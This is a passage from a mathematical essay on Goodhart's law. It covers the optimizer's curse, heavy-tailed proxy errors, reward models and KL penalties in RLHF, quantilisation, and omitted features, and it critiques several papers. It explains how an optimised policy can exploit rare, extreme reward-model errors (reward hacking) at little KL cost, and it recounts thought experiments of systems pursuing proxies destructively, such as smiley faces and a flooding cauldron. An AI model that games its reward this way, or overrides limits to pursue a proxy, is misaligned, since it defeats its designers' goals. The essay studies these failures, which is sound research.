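The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top scorer therefore gets about 90.5 marks, and the formula puts that applicant's understanding at 75.9, which is 2.59 standard deviations above the average. A perfect exam would have found someone at 82.4, or 3.24 standard deviations. The ratio of the two gains is exactly the correlation:

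expected gain in G = ρ × gain from perfect selection.

This holds for any number of applicants. If σ is the standard deviation of G, a score k standard deviations above average is kσ/ρ marks above average, and multiplying by ρ² gives ρkσ.

Correlation plays the same role here as optimisation efficiency did for gradual adjustment. The two are equal when G and M are weighted sums of the same independent normal features with equal variance, because the correlation is then the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors.

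The exam's errors lose a fifth of the gain. A perfect exam could reach the same 2.59 standard deviations with only about 130 applicants, so the effort of attracting and testing the other 870 is wasted. More selection still always helps in this model, and with a million applicants the expected gain rises to about 3.89 standard deviations. This result depends on the errors being normal and independent of G, and heavy-tailed discrepancies can behave very differently.

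### The optimizer's curse

The university that admits the top scorer will also be disappointed, since it expected 90.5 and got 75.9, a difference of 14.6 marks. The value it lost is smaller, at 6.5 marks, because lost value is measured against choosing the best applicant. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this kind of disappointment in business decisions, where an executive picks the plan that analysts have given the highest estimated value.

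The curse needs no assumption about normal distributions. It needs only estimates that are right on average for each option. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then M_k is at least M_b, because k was the choice, and G_k is at most G_b, because b is the best. It follows that

M_k − G_k ≥ M_b − G_b.

The right-hand side averages zero, so the average disappointment on the left can't be negative. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the average disappointment is zero only if the estimates never lead to a wrong choice.

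The average disappointment grows with the number of options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options that all have the same true value and independent normal errors. The average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives 3.24 for 1,000 options. No value is lost in these cases, because all the options are equally good.

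The curse shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the original paper indicated. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time. The paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22 for this case, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54 after finding a fault in their simulation. At a separation of two standard deviations, the choice is right 92% of the time, and the corrected average disappointment is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

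Errors do less damage when all the options share them. Suppose two plans are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the winning estimate is too high by 5 on average. If the errors are always the same, the winning estimate is right on average. The examiners who add marks to every paper also make a shared error, but here nobody knows how large it is.

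Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one knew beforehand. The decision maker starts with a probability distribution for the true values, called a prior, updates it on the estimates using Bayes' rule, and chooses the option with the highest updated average. For the exam, the updated average is 50 + 0.64(M − 50). This turns the top score of 90.5 into an expectation of 75.9 and removes the disappointment.

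The correction doesn't change who gets in, because the formula moves every score towards 50 by the same proportion and so keeps applicants in the same order. The university now has a realistic expectation, but it has recovered none of the 6.5 marks it lost, because a correction that preserves the ranking can't recover lost optimisation efficiency.

The choice can change when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one applicant scores 85 on a short test whose error has a standard deviation of 10, and another scores 80 on the full exam. The short test gets a weight of 10²/(10² + 10²) = 0.5, so the first applicant's expected understanding is 67.5. The second applicant's is 69.2, which makes them the better choice despite their lower score.

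Ignoring differences in reliability can cause much larger losses than this. In an example from Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, five actions are each worth $10, with estimates off by about $2, and another five each lose $20, with estimates off by about $100. Someone who picks the highest estimate will choose a losing action about nine times in ten. Rankings of schools and hospitals have the same problem, which *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker) treats as selecting the best from measurements of unequal precision. Companies that run many online experiments and adopt the winners also face it. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and five co-authors, 2026) reports that a correction of this type reduced bias more than existing methods did, both in simulations and in evaluations at Meta.

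All of this depends on the prior. If the university greatly overestimates how much understanding varies, it will shrink the scores too little and still be disappointed. The Bayesian correction is itself a proxy, and an optimiser can exploit its mistakes. Arbital argues that a search over a very large number of options will tend to find the places where the prior, or the assumed size of the errors, is wrong.

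A second measurement avoids the need for a prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that if people choose using one estimate and judge the winner by a second, independent one, the second is right on average. If the top scorer sat a fresh exam, the expected result would be 75.9. But the errors in the two estimates must be independent. If half of the error variance came from exam technique, which an applicant brings to every sitting, the second result would average about 83.2, still more than seven marks too high.

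### Why the usual error analysis misses the gap

Machine learning has a standard way of dividing up what goes wrong when a system learns from data. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, start from a loss, which is a formula that scores each prediction, and a fixed distribution from which the data come. They then compare four predictors by their average loss on that distribution:

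- f*, the best predictor possible
- f*_F, the best predictor within the family F that the designer has chosen, such as networks of a certain size
- f_n, the member of the family that best fits the n training examples
- f̃_n, the predictor that the training algorithm actually returns when it stops.

The gap between f* and f*_F is approximation error, which arises because the family is too limited. The gap between f*_F and f_n is estimation error, which arises because the data are a finite sample. The gap between f_n and f̃_n is optimisation error, which arises because the algorithm stops before finding the exact best fit. A larger family reduces approximation error but tends to increase estimation error. More data reduce estimation error. In the basic case, the bound on estimation error shrinks like 1/√n, so halving the bound takes four times as much data.

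A model's fit to the training data only approximates what the designer cares about, so there is little point in perfecting it. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on one random example at a time, is one of the worst methods for minimising the training loss. Bottou and Bousquet find that it still gives the best predictions on new data when computing time is the limit, because the time it saves goes into processing more examples.

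A reward model's loss measures how badly it predicts which answer graders prefer. Approximation error means the network can't represent the graders' pattern of choices, estimation error means it has seen too few comparisons, and optimisation error means training ended early. A reward model with none of these errors could still be a bad proxy. In Gans's three-output example, it would reproduce the graders' faulty scores exactly, and so give the worst answer the highest score.

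None of the three errors measures the gap between M and G, because all three are defined for a given loss. If the graders' preferences differ from what the designer wants, that difference is already in f*, the predictor that the analysis treats as perfect. Arbital makes a similar distinction for an AI system that is uncertain about its objective and learns more over time. The system's estimate can converge on the target its designers formally specified without that target getting any closer to what they meant.

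This limits what we can conclude from Fronsdal's network. His training and test points came from the same source and he scored them with the same loss, so the gap between training and test loss was estimation error, which more data would have narrowed. He also suggests that a more powerful model can often fix regressional error. That is true when the problem is approximation error, but when the graders reward the wrong thing, a more powerful reward model reproduces their mistake more accurately.

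### What a more accurate proxy buys

In the two-dial example, the proxy puts the best setting of y at 1 when it should be 0. If a proxy that took more resources put it at ½, the final shortfall in G would drop from 0.5 to 0.125. Halving the error cuts the shortfall to a quarter because the goal is nearly flat around its peak, so small errors there reduce it only slightly. The same improvement therefore helps more when made to a poor proxy than to a good one.

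When the task is selection, a fixed budget forces a trade-off between measuring each option accurately and measuring more options. Suppose the university can pay for 1,000 exam sittings. It can test 1,000 applicants once each, or test fewer applicants several times and average their scores, which divides the variance of the error by the number of sittings per applicant.

| Applicants | Sittings each | Correlation of average score with G | Expected gain in G (standard deviations) |
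|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.80 | 2.59 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.88 | 2.68 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.94 | 2.64 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.97 | 2.44 |

Testing half as many people twice is slightly better than testing everyone once. At ten sittings each, the extra accuracy doesn't make up for having too few people to choose from. The differences are small across most of the table, so a designer with errors like these doesn't need to find the exact balance between the number of people and the number of tests each.

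Averaging removes only errors that vary from one sitting to the next. If half of the error variance comes from exam technique that stays the same across sittings, no number of sittings can raise the correlation above 0.88. Testing 500 people twice then gives 2.55 standard deviations, which is worse than testing 1,000 once. To do better, the university would have to pay for a different kind of evidence, such as an interview or a piece of extended work. Similarly, collecting more labels from the same graders doesn't remove the errors those graders make consistently.

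### Does lost efficiency deserve the name?

Regressional error leaves the relation between the proxy and the goal intact, so whether it counts as Goodhart's law depends on which version of the law you use. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's original list, argues that regressional error fits neither of the usual formulations, using the example of choosing basketball players by height. The tallest candidate probably isn't the best player, but if seven-foot players are still better on average than 6′3″ players, height predicts ability as it did before.

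If the law said only that people who optimise an imperfect proxy will often miss the goal, it would cover regressional error but be close to a truism. The post argues for a narrower version that covers only failures beyond those the imperfect correlation already implies. It allows a possible exception for cases where highly correlated measures lose more at the extremes than people naively expect. The 870 wasted applicants are a fair candidate, since few people would guess that a proxy with a correlation of 0.8 would waste so many.

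The loss looks worse than it is when only the top scorers are studied. Across all applicants, exam scores and understanding have a correlation of 0.80. Among the top 1% of scorers, the correlation is only about 0.38, because their scores are so close together that the errors account for most of the differences in understanding. The errors are the same size in both groups, but a university that studied only the students it admitted might wrongly conclude that the exam had stopped working. Abandoning the exam would make admissions worse.

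The post's objection is right about the ordinary meaning of the law, and the distinction affects what a designer should do. If the only error is regressional, the designer should keep optimising but expect the winner to be worse than its proxy score suggests, whereas once efficiency has turned negative, the designer should stop optimising.

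## Mathematical results: when rare errors decide the outcome

In the admissions example, choosing from more applicants always raised the winner's expected understanding. That result depended on the exam's errors following a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. If large errors are more common, the top-ranked applicants can be people who scored highly almost entirely because of error.

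### What a very high score consists of

A high proxy score, M = G + ξ, can come from a high G, a high ξ, or some of each. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and standard normal, with density proportional to e^(−x²/2), and that an option scores 6. A split of 3 and 3 has a joint density proportional to e^(−9), while a split of 6 and 0 has one proportional to e^(−18), so the even split is about 8,100 times as likely. A high score is then evidence that both G and ξ are high.

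Now suppose that both densities fall like e^(−√x). The even split gives e^(−3.46) and the lopsided one e^(−2.45), so the lopsided split is nearly three times as likely. At a score of 100 it is 63 times as likely. One large contribution explains the whole score, and the outcome depends on whether it came from G or from ξ. Such distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are far more common than in an exponential distribution. The exponential density, e^(−x), marks the boundary because it makes every split equally likely.

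*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states a theorem for the case where ξ is independent of G. If ξ is heavy-tailed (strictly, subexponential, a slightly stronger condition) and G has a sufficiently lighter tail than ξ, the average G of the options that pass approaches the average for all options as the required score rises. If the tail of ξ is lighter than exponential and G has no upper limit, the average G of the selected options rises without limit.

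The post calls the first outcome catastrophic, but in this model it is no worse than choosing at random. An applicant with a higher G needs less luck to reach any given score, so independent errors can't make the selected group worse on average than the whole pool. However, the university loses everything it had gained from milder selection.

### Three proxies with the same correlation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between M and G among the top fraction α of options. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to near zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong if it turns negative, so that further selection does harm.

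They find that when G and ξ are both normal, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. For the university's exam, it is still 0.24 among the top one in a million, and expected understanding keeps rising throughout.

Other errors behave very differently, even when the proxy looks equally good at the start. Suppose G is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and M has a correlation of 0.9 with G. The table gives the average G of the selected group for three kinds of error. The power-law error has a density that falls like x^(−3.5), a case El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot.

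| Share selected | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 48% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Top one in a million | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

With exponential errors, the average G of the selected options stops rising once selection narrows to about the top 14%. Past that point, every option needs some positive error to pass. Raising the threshold by one unit then cuts every option's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of options in the selected group stays the same.

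With power-law errors, the average falls back almost to 0.5. When a power-law error exceeds x, the average excess is proportional to x. An option with a low G needs a large error to reach the threshold, so if it does, it tends to overshoot by more than a better option would. The worst options in the selected group therefore have the highest scores, on average, and the correlation turns negative.

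A designer who had only selected the top 10% could not distinguish these proxies by their results, and would probably prefer the power-law one. The designer could not see the problem from its correlation of 0.9 either.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from cases like the last column. They suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between M and G across all options. This comes to 48% at a correlation of 0.9 (the paper prints 49%) and 14% at 0.99. To select the top 1% safely, a designer would need a correlation of 0.99995.

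The rule applies to a bounded goal with power-law errors, and it seems too strict even there. In the table, the average G rises from 0.75 to 0.90 between the top 48% and the top 10%. With a correlation of 0.99 and the same type of error, stricter selection keeps helping until about the top 3.5%. Part of the gap comes from a scaling error in the paper, which at one point uses 1 instead of 1/12 as the variance of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rule also relies on the correlation within the selected group, which in the table's power-law case turns negative at around the top quarter, while stricter selection is still raising the average G.

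For other distributions the rule is much further off. If G and ξ are both normal and the overall correlation is 0.99, the correlation is still about 0.7 among the top one in 50 billion. If both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation approaches 1 as selection gets stricter, so the proxy becomes a better guide. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also plot a case where the error has the heavier tail, yet the strong form of the law appears only at around one in four million. Following the rule would mean stopping at the top 0.4%.

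Using several graders can reduce the danger. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests averaging many evaluations to smooth out heavy tails, but adds that truly independent evaluations are hard to get. With the errors in the table, averaging ten independent graders makes a given large error about 30 times rarer, but the tail is still a power law and will still dominate under strong enough selection. Taking the median of three graders works better against extremes, because the median is hugely wrong only if at least two graders make a huge error at the same time. If each grader independently has a one in 1,000 chance of such an error, the chance that the median is hugely wrong is about three in a million.

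### When the error depends on the goal

These results assume that an option's error is independent of its quality, which is often false. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of people rating AI-written research plans. Ambitious plans can do more good or harm than modest ones and are harder to evaluate, so both their quality (G) and the error in their ratings (ξ) vary more.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. They use "benign" for the case in which the correlation goes to zero but G still reaches its maximum. This is what happens when G and ξ are jointly normal and G varies more than ξ. If a is the variance of G, b the variance of ξ and c their covariance, the average G above a high threshold m is approximately

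m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

For the university's exam, with c = 0, the fraction is the familiar 0.64.

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. Their proof covers only jointly normal variables with a larger than b, and the conclusion fails outside that case. Suppose ξ and G have standard deviations of 20 and 10, and their correlation is −0.75. Then c is −150 and the fraction is −0.25, so a higher mark is evidence of less understanding.

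*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a subtler example. The true value G is standard normal. Options with G between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every value of G. But very high scores come almost entirely from options in the middle range with large positive errors, so the average G among high scorers never rises much above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because options with G near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score.) If every option had the same error as those in the middle, the average G would rise without limit. Measuring the best options more accurately therefore makes strong selection worse, because those options can no longer reach a very high score through a large positive error.

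Majka and El-Mhamdi's most surprising result is that, with heavy-tailed errors, strong selection can drive the average G down to zero, its worst possible value, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. They let G follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and construct the errors ξ so that options with a low G tend to have large errors. The density of ξ falls like x^(−b), so a larger b means a lighter tail.

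The reason is that in their construction the average G of options whose error exceeds x is

(η/x)^(b−1),

where η is the smallest possible error, and this is also the probability that an error exceeds x. The rarer an error is, the worse the options that have it. With η = 1 and b = 3, errors above 10 occur once in 100 and go with an average G of 0.01. With b = 5, they occur once in 10,000 and go with an average G of 0.0001.

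However, this compares the two tails at the same proxy score, which takes far stricter selection to reach when the tail is light. If the same share of options is selected instead, and selection is very strict, the average G is close to that share for both tails, so the top one in ten million have an average G of about one ten-millionth. Under milder selection the lighter tail is better. With b = 5, most of the top 1% score highly because of a high G, whereas with b = 3 almost all of them do so because of a large error. In this example a lighter tail is therefore no worse for a designer who decides in advance what share to select, but it is worse for one who keeps searching until something reaches a very high target score.

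When the error depends on the goal, selection can also do worse than chance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G, yet the expected goal falls without limit as selection gets stronger. This happens because the error has its heaviest tail where G is worst, so very high scores come from there.

The paper also simulates a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions change what its users want. The proxy uses the right formula to predict satisfaction but underestimates how much past recommendations shape a user's stated preferences. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true score was 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true score of only 986.

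Many proxies have small, harmless errors across one range of situations and large errors across another. Smiles are a fair guide to happiness among ordinary people, but a world full of smiling mannequins would contain no extra happiness. Independent noise is a poor model of this kind of error, because the size of the error depends on the situation. The tail of the error distribution in the familiar range therefore gives no information about the errors an optimiser will encounter outside it.

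### A small error in a rare answer

Gans's example with three answers shows that a proxy doesn't need large errors to do harm. The best policy under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(proxy score / β),

where β is the penalty weight that Gans calls λ, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, derives from this formula that the ratio between two outputs' probabilities is their starting ratio times exp(difference in score / β).

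| β | Share of C | KL divergence | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.55 | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces B with A. A scores 0.14 more than B and is also better, so true quality rises, peaking at about 0.862 near β = 0.035. By then B has almost gone, and further optimisation mainly replaces A with C. C scores only 0.02 more than A and starts out about 25 times rarer, so it overtakes A only under strong optimisation, at about β = 0.006. Between β = 0.04 and the limit, the proxy score rises by 0.023 and true quality falls by 0.461.

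The largest error in this example is 0.28 in absolute value, and bounded errors can't be heavy-tailed, so harm doesn't require heavy tails. It is enough that a bad answer scores slightly higher than the good ones, even if it is rare at first. Quality also falls from 0.743 to 0.4, which could not happen if the errors were independent of quality.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies bounded scores like these but uses the word "tail" differently. It calls a tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum, and light when such answers are extremely rare. In its model, the weight of the tail can vary from prompt to prompt, so the same amount of optimisation can carry different risks.

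### Why a KL penalty can fail

In the table, a KL penalty with a well-chosen β lets the model drop B while keeping C rare. Kwa and colleagues prove that this kind of penalty can fail completely when the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed.

Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, a heavy tail. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Now change the policy so that 1% of its answers score above 1,000 and the rest are as before. The average score rises by at least 10. When a set of answers goes from a tiny probability q to a small probability p, the KL divergence is about

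p × ln(p/q) − p,

which here comes to 0.15. Alternatively, the policy could give one answer in 100,000 a score above a million. This also adds at least 10 to the average, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. By using rarer and more extreme answers, a policy can achieve any average score at almost no cost in KL divergence.

Such a policy has hardly improved. In the second version, 99,999 of every 100,000 answers are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues show that if true quality is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero must have nearly the same average quality as the reference policy. This is not guaranteed if true quality is itself heavy-tailed, and according to the companion post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, average quality could then even fall to minus infinity.

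The trick doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), both versions of the policy have a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the best policy rises without limit as the weight on the penalty falls towards zero.

The negative theorem shows that these bad policies exist, not that training will find them. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from answers the model produces, so it will not find a one-in-a-billion answer unless milder versions lead to it. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty weight, the score and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow, which might allow quality to rise too. They worry more about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value. The model can then raise its score further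 by making rare cheating answers more extreme, and offset the added KL divergence by letting ordinary answers get worse.

Capping the reward prevents extreme scores, but it also makes the proxy worse if the true goal is heavy-tailed. For example, Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

The theorem's practical importance depends on the tails of real reward models' scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, and those for Llama's sequences looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify, but random tokens are a less realistic test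 than Llama's writing.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence they found was so unlikely that using it for 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35, while raising the average score by less than 0.03. Choosing at random from the top one in 630,000 of Llama's answers would produce the same divergence and, by their account, raise the average score far more.

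This is fairly good evidence that these two models did not have the weakness that the theorem describes. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general. Both models were small, the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a light-tailed score does not strictly guarantee a light-tailed error. Later work may not have filled this gap. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) test heavy-tailed rewards that they create by transforming scores or adding noise, so their results don't show how common heavy tails are.

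Light tails also don't explain why other researchers had already seen true quality fall when they optimised against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depended on quality, as C's error does in the three-answer example. If so, examining the tail of the scores would not reveal the cause.

### Limiting how much more likely an answer can become

KL divergence misses the extreme policies because it averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. Making something ten million times more likely adds little to the average if it still happens only 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing it with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give more weight to large increases. The version of order 2 is

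D₂ = ln(sum of new probability² / old probability).

D₂ is about 11.5 for the policy that scores above 1,000 on 1% of its answers. For the policy that scores above a million on one answer in 100,000, D₂ rises to about 18.4, although the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003. Limiting D₂ limits the damage from the discrepancy. If ξ has a standard deviation of σ under the reference policy, its average can rise by at most σ√(e^D₂ − 1), however heavy its tail. With D₂ = 0.69, for example, the average discrepancy can rise by at most one standard deviation.

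Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter limit in 2016, under the name quantilisation. Instead of choosing the option with the highest proxy score, a quantiliser takes the top fraction q of what the reference policy would do, ranked by proxy score, and picks from it at random. This multiplies the probability of any option by at most 1/q. It follows that, for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost ≤ (expected cost under the reference policy) / q.

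The bound holds for any proxy errors, however they depend on the goal. It requires only that the reference policy rarely does anything terrible. If that policy causes a disaster once in a million uses, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 causes one no more than once in 100,000 uses.

With the three answers and q = 0.5, the quantiliser picks C 4% of the time and A 96% of the time, for an average quality of 0.88. This is slightly better than the best result under a KL penalty, because the quantiliser removes B and only doubles the share of C. With q = 0.1, C's share rises to 20% and the average falls to 0.80. With q = 0.02, the quantiliser always picks C.

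Quantilisation gives up most of the benefit of a very good proxy. In the earlier comparison of three kinds of error, q is the share selected. If the errors are normal, stopping at 10% gives up a further 0.08. The protection also weakens when a system acts in steps. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 2^10 = 1,024 times more likely. To keep the original bound, the designer would have to apply the limit to whole sequences.

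### Does an unknown breaking point call for a limit?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David use the tail theorems to argue for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Developers can't write down the goal G, so they can't know the distribution of the discrepancy ξ either. Under the theorems, the outcome depends on that distribution, so nobody can tell in advance whether optimisation will help, become useless or do harm, or at what point its effect will change. The discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained, so its tail is unlikely to be lighter than the goal's. They conclude that strong Goodhart is "a plausible default" and suggest stopping optimisation early, with a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

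None of these theorems shows that harm is the default when the regime is unknown. They derive the outcome from a given distribution but don't establish which distributions are common. The condition for avoiding harm is also looser than the argument assumes. If ξ is independent of G and has a lighter-than-exponential tail, strong selection works even when G's tail is lighter still. Heavy-tailed independent errors can make the average G fall from its peak, but never below its starting value.

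A large number of unconstrained dimensions also doesn't show that rare errors will decide the outcome, because the sum of many small independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. More dimensions do give an optimiser more places to find a bad option with a high score, which is a reasonable concern. But that is a claim about how errors depend on quality, and it needs separate evidence for each kind of proxy.

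The claim that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand is stronger. A correlation of 0.9 and good results at the top 10% were consistent with all three kinds of error. But developers can often look for the breaking point as they optimise. If they optimised the three-answer model in stages and graded 20 answers at β = 0.01, they would have a better than 99% chance of seeing C while average quality was still above its starting level. The case for a fixed limit is strongest where this approach fails, which happens when graders can't recognise a bad answer or when a single bad answer does irreversible damage.

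Designers who don't know where the proxy starts to fail also don't know where to limit optimisation. Stopping early with a safety margin requires some idea of where that point is. Restricting the model's capacity might not help, since a less capable model can still find a simple bad answer that scores well. Quantilisation comes closer to a principled limit, because the designer can set q from the risk they will accept and the reference policy's track record, without knowing where the proxy fails.

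A designer can also justify a limit without believing that harm is the default. Suppose the errors in the earlier comparison are either normal or power-law, and the designer must choose between the top 10% and the top one in a million. Choosing the top one in a million gains 0.08 over the top 10% if the errors are normal and loses 0.39 if they follow the power law. Stopping at 10% is better on average if the probability of power-law errors is more than about one in six.

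## Mathematical results: what happens to features the proxy leaves out

The tail theorems treat the discrepancy between proxy and goal as random. When a designer leaves a feature out of the proxy, the discrepancy can be completely predictable, and the damage depends on how the optimiser changes that feature.

In an often-quoted passage of *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may get a very bad result, as King Midas did when everything he touched turned to gold.

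Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes a related idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. The highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an edge of the range of possible solutions, where it looks like a very strange case of what the designer wanted, or not a case of it at all. When Bill Hibbard suggested training AI systems to make people smile, Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill space with molecule-sized smiley faces. The proxy counts faces and ignores their size, so the system would make them tiny to get more faces from the same amount of matter.

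In Arbital's other example, a system told to fill a cauldron floods the building because more water scores higher. The designer might forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, but the system could then build other machines to move it. A pass mark of four buckets doesn't help either, since the system can raise its chance of passing from 99.9% to 99.99% by building machines that keep refilling the cauldron. These are thought experiments, and Arbital only hypothesises that simple patches will fail.

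In this remark, Russell doesn't explain why an optimiser would change a variable that the proxy doesn't depend on, since changing it doesn't directly improve the proxy's value.

### Competition for a fixed budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) represents a state of the world as a list of n features, each with a lowest possible value. The goal, G, rises with every feature, while the proxy, M, rises with some of them and leaves out the rest. Every feature uses resources, and a state is feasible only if its total resource use stays within a fixed limit. The omitted features therefore use up resources that the optimiser could put towards the proxy.

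Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles at a state that maximises M, every omitted feature is at its lowest value. Suppose one omitted feature were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would leave M unchanged and free some resources. Using those resources to increase a feature that M includes would raise M, so M can't have been at its maximum. The argument works for any optimisation method that reaches the maximum, even if M gains almost nothing from the exchange and G loses a great deal.

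Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. G is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The designers include only the first two in the proxy M, partly because well-being is hard to measure. Suppose the service starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, so G is 16. An optimiser that first uses the spare resources and then draws equally on diversity and well-being will raise G to its maximum of 20, with every feature at 5. If it continues until M is at its maximum, revenue and engagement rise to 7.1, the other two fall to 0, and G drops to 14.1.

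A second theorem gives a condition under which the harm has no limit. The condition, called compactness, is that for any value u, the set of states that stay within the resource limit and have a G of at least u is closed and bounded. Going far enough in any direction therefore either exceeds the resource limit or brings G below u. The condition tends to hold when each feature brings diminishing returns or takes more resources to increase as it grows. If it holds, then for any level of G, however low, fully optimising an incomplete proxy leads to a lower one, provided that some omitted feature can fall low enough.

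Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the recommendation example meets this condition, but their cost formula doesn't fit the model. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The optimiser would stop at zero, and G would never end below 14.1 with this proxy.

### Two starting points, one destination

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper, uses a smaller example that does fit. There are two features, x for happiness and y for beauty, and neither can fall below 0. The goal is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the limit on resources is

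2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The discrepancy is therefore −y, without noise. In the best feasible state, x and y are both about 3.32, which gives a G of 6.64. Suppose the optimiser first uses spare resources to raise x, and reduces y only when it has to.

| Stage | From (3, 3) | G | From (2, 2) | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | 6 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Spare resources used up | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 | (4, 2) | 6 |
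| Proxy at its maximum | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

Both paths end at the same point, where the goal G is lower than at the first starting point and slightly higher than at the second. Neth says that the goal does not decrease from (2, 2), which is true if we compare only the start with the finish. Along the path in the table, G rises to 6 and then falls by 1.75, so over-optimisation happens from both starting points.

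The example satisfies the compactness condition, but lowering the bound on y shows how the harm can become unlimited. If y could fall to −100, the optimiser would reduce it to that value, and G would end at about −95.7. This would raise x by only 0.07.

One of Neth's two criticisms of compactness as an explanation of why proxies fail is that it is too weak. Compactness doesn't depend on the starting point or the actual lower bounds, so it holds equally for the path that ends in a loss and the path that ends in a gain. In the second case, the zero bound on y prevents a loss.

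He also finds the compactness condition too strong, because it excludes any goal that has a worst possible value. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The optimiser behaves exactly as before, and from (3, 3) it still ends somewhere worse than it started, but compactness now fails. This is consistent with the theorem, since harm can't be unlimited if G can't fall below 0, but it shows that compactness is the wrong condition for ordinary failures, where harm is limited.

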